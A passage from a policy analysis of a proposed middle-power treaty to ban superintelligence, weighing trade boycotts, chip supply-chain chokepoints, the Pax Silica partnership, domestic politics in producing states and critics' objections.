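| Companies earn $400 billion a year | $60 billion | $100 billion | 1.7 |
| Treaty cuts the chance by 1 point | $15 billion | $20 billion | 1.3 |
| Treaty cuts the chance by 20 points | $15 billion | $400 billion | 26.7 |
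| Prize is worth $500 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 1.7 |
| Prize is worth $10 trillion | $15 billion | $500 billion | 33.3 |

A government that expects the race to end in three years would lose only $45 billion in sales by then if it stayed out of the treaty. It would join only if joining cut its chance of winning by less than 2.25 percentage points, or if it valued winning at less than $900 billion.

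Judging by these numbers, lost sales could persuade a producer to accept rules that hardly slow it down, such as outside audits. A treaty that prevented superintelligence would reduce the producer's chance of winning to almost nothing. If a government thought its chance was 40 percent without the treaty, joining would cost it $800 billion, equal to 53 years of lost sales.

The most important assumption is that the prize is worth having. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence really would give one country decisive military power, racing towards it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system, and of damage to democracy at home. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the winner loses control, at a cost to it of $20 trillion. The expected value of winning, in trillions, is then

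2(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 2 − 22*q*,

which is negative if *q* is more than about 9 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. A government that believed this would not want to win the race at all, and would need no trade penalty to favour a treaty that also stopped its rivals. The modelling paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores the same idea, that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. A coalition might therefore achieve more by changing what the producers believe about the risk than by refusing to buy from them.

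A boycott would also hurt the coalition. In this example, its members pay $30 billion a year for AI services. If those services are worth $60 billion a year to the businesses and people who use them, giving them up would cost the coalition a net $30 billion a year, twice the profit the producer would lose. Some customers could switch to models that anyone can download, but many of the best come from China, the other producer. Companies in member states would constantly press their governments to end the ban.

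### Who controls the inputs

Refusing to supply a producer could do more damage, because very few companies make the equipment and parts for advanced AI chips.

| Input | Main suppliers | American influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | Direct |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | An ASML plant in California makes the light source |
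| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | TSMC also has a plant in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Direct over Micron |

ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company sells anything comparable. ASML took nearly two decades to get from a first prototype to chips on the market. Chinese engineers reportedly completed a prototype of their own in early 2025, and the government wants it to make working chips by 2028. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

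Some inputs are easier to replace. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Japan eventually lifted the restrictions, but they had given South Korea a lasting reason to buy elsewhere. A coalition that cut off supplies would gain several years of influence at most and would probably lose part of the market permanently.

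Restricting the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment would also affect China and the United States differently. China already cannot buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government has blocked their export under American pressure. A coalition could tighten that restriction but has little left to withhold. The United States has far more to lose, but it could retaliate by withholding the Californian light source that ASML needs to build its machines and the American software that chip designers everywhere depend on. Micron and the Arizona plant would give the United States some supply of its own, though both use ASML's machines and need its spare parts.

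Even a complete cut-off would leave the producer with the chips it already owned. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it has 10 million AI chips, normally buys 6 million more a year, and retires 10 percent of its stock each year.

| | Chips with normal supply | Chips after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 million | 10.0 million |
| After one year | 15.0 million | 9.0 million |
| After two years | 19.5 million | 8.1 million |
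| After three years | 23.6 million | 7.3 million |

After three years the producer has less than a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, but still nearly three quarters of those it started with. Better software would also let each chip do more. According to Barnett, estimates suggest that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, the remaining 7.3 million chips could do what would have taken about 197 million at the start. The real figure would probably be lower, because a shortage of chips would slow research on better software.

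Training a model also takes far more chips than using it afterwards. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single small cluster can run the finished model. A coalition that cut off chip supplies after a dangerous model existed would therefore be too late to stop the model's owner from using it.

### Pax Silica

The countries that supply these inputs have been organising, but under American leadership. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. By the summer of 2026 its members included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece all joined on the same day that June (XYZ, *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*).

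On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten countries reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They also plan five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security.

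Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to Anews. They may not have done so, since Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described an agreement among ten countries on 3 December. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reports that the Commission had earlier objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on the EU's freedom to regulate. In June 2026 the EU signed the original Pax Silica declaration, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

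The Netherlands and Taiwan were not among the ten signatories, so the new text does not cover the only maker of EUV machines or the main manufacturer of advanced chips. South Korea, which makes most of the memory, and Japan, which supplies chemicals and equipment, both signed. India also signed, and a middle-power coalition would find it hard to reach 20 percent of the world's population without it.

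The Pax Silica declaration is not binding and does not forbid signatories from restricting their exports to the United States. Members have also continued to engage with China on AI. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI with Chinese leaders, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI organisation.

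China also has a chokepoint, in mineral refining. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. A coalition that put pressure on both producers could therefore lose American software and Chinese minerals at the same time, whereas Pax Silica's members have at least one superpower on their side.

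### Influence inside the producing states

A treaty among other countries could also help people in a producing state who already want limits, and there may be many of them in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found in a poll that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result.

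An agreement would give legislators a tested text with definitions and thresholds they could copy. They could also write a law that took effect only when other countries accepted the same limit. This would partly answer the objection that restraint at home just helps foreign rivals, but only if China were among those countries. Some American campaigners already want both national and international limits. An essay in Persuasion, an American magazine, calls for a ban on superintelligence in the United States and an international agreement to deter other countries.

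Courts would have fewer grounds to act, because an American judge would not enforce a treaty that the United States had not ratified. The Syngenta case suggests a narrower basis for a lawsuit. The court there let farmers sue a company that had sold seed before China approved it. If the coalition banned products that relied on a certain AI model, American exporters who lost sales might similarly claim that the model's developer had been careless. Their case would be weaker because they would have chosen to use the model, while many of the farmers had never bought the seed.

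The coalition could regulate AI companies' staff more directly. A state may regulate what its citizens do abroad, and many researchers at American AI companies come from countries such as Britain, Canada, France and India. If those countries adopted a rule like the one in the MIRI draft, their citizens could face prosecution at home for doing banned research in California. Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so losing some of them would matter. But some would become American citizens, and their home countries would lose them permanently.

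Voter support is the least certain part of this route. Public support for the nuclear ban treaty did not persuade Japan's government to join, and Americans' support for the treaty fell when they heard their government's objections. An administration that opposed an AI treaty could make similar security arguments, with China as its main example.

China has no competitive national elections, and its courts and company staff have little power to oppose the leadership. If a foreign treaty influenced only American politics, it might slow the United States and let China catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, raises the concern about rivals by citing the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan in September 2025 to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

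### Leicht's criticism and the rival strategies

Anton Leicht criticised the middle-power plan in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026). He praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what their goal would require, but thinks those requirements show that the plan cannot work. Members would have to commit everything with no safe way to withdraw, and each could gain a great deal by deserting the others.

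The worked example shows why members would be tempted to leave the boycott. A country that leaves regains its AI services immediately, and the United States could also offer it cheap access to the newest models. The remaining members would then exert less pressure while giving up just as much. South Korea and the Netherlands could expect the best offers, because the coalition would need them most.

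In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that middle powers compete to make good use of frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht also proposes that they supply the American AI industry with parts, advanced manufacturing and data centres in return for reliable access to its models. If that failed, they could build a frontier model together. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, he estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay, and doubts that they will build it.

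Others would use the chokepoints to bargain for access. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, describes Judith Dada's outline for combining Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment and energy from Canada and Norway. He admits that the United States might split off the members one at a time, but says that a joint model could fail in the same way. Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers first to secure access to frontier AI and keep their economic and military strength, and then to insist that any superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush them.

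These strategies compete with a ban for the same resources. The Netherlands can promise ASML's machines in exchange for access to American models or withhold them to stop those models, but not both. A coalition seeking access is also easier to hold together, since each member gets something useful immediately. But access is not guaranteed, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

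One of the proposal's authors has accepted that the first version did not address pressure on individual members. He suggested very heavy penalties for any country that deserts, and argued that members would hold firm if their leaders truly believed that superintelligence would end their country's independence or kill its people. He agreed that shallower motives would be easy to break. The plan therefore depends on a belief that few governments have expressed. Countries that shared this belief would also need fewer penalties to stay in the agreement.

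### Must the United States and China come first?

The case for starting with the two producers depends on who can build frontier AI. Without them, every other country could comply with the treaty and superintelligence could still be built. If both agreed to stop, they could offer or deny almost any other country what it needs, and Scher and colleagues think they could attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones.

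An agreement that starts with the main producing states also faces serious obstacles. Each would have to let the other verify that it had no secret project, including in military data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this problem with the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. As a smaller first step, it suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

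An agreement between the superpowers would also need to account for states that do not join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers one that covers NATO and China but leaves out some weaker states. If one of those states obtained enough chips, it could start to catch up once it had a data centre, and the fastest large one so far took about four months to build. He therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. This short notice protects members from falling behind but makes the agreement easy to abandon.

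Supporters of the middle-power plan accept that the United States and China must eventually join, but argue that waiting for the two to agree leaves everyone else with no influence over whether they do. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On that view, the superpowers mostly need to understand the danger, and a group of worried governments could help convince them. But each superpower would also have to trust the other to stop, and a coalition without access to either country's data centres could not give them that assurance.

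### The argument about timing

Both sides agree that pressure works better early. In the worked example, a government that expects the race to last ten more years would lose more from lost sales than from joining the treaty, but one that expects the race to end in three years would not. As superintelligence came closer, the government would probably also become more confident of winning, and it would give up more by joining.

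Barnett adds practical reasons to hurry. Governments can track new chips fairly easily while a handful of factories make them all, but chips already sold are much harder to find. If somebody trains a dangerous model, other countries may never be able to confirm that its owner has deleted every copy.

The proposal's critics argue that if American or Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is two to five years away, they will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The author who replied called this objection reasonable and said it was why the plan includes the right to self-defence. He thought harsh economic measures might still slow the superpowers' programmes long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent.

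That reply relies on the part of the plan that is most dangerous and has the weakest legal basis. The economic measures would have the best chance of working while superintelligence still seemed distant, but governments would then have the least reason to pay for them. The low threshold partly addresses this. Countries could sign early, at little cost until the coalition had enough members for the agreement to take effect, and show one another that they were serious before they had to confront a superpower.
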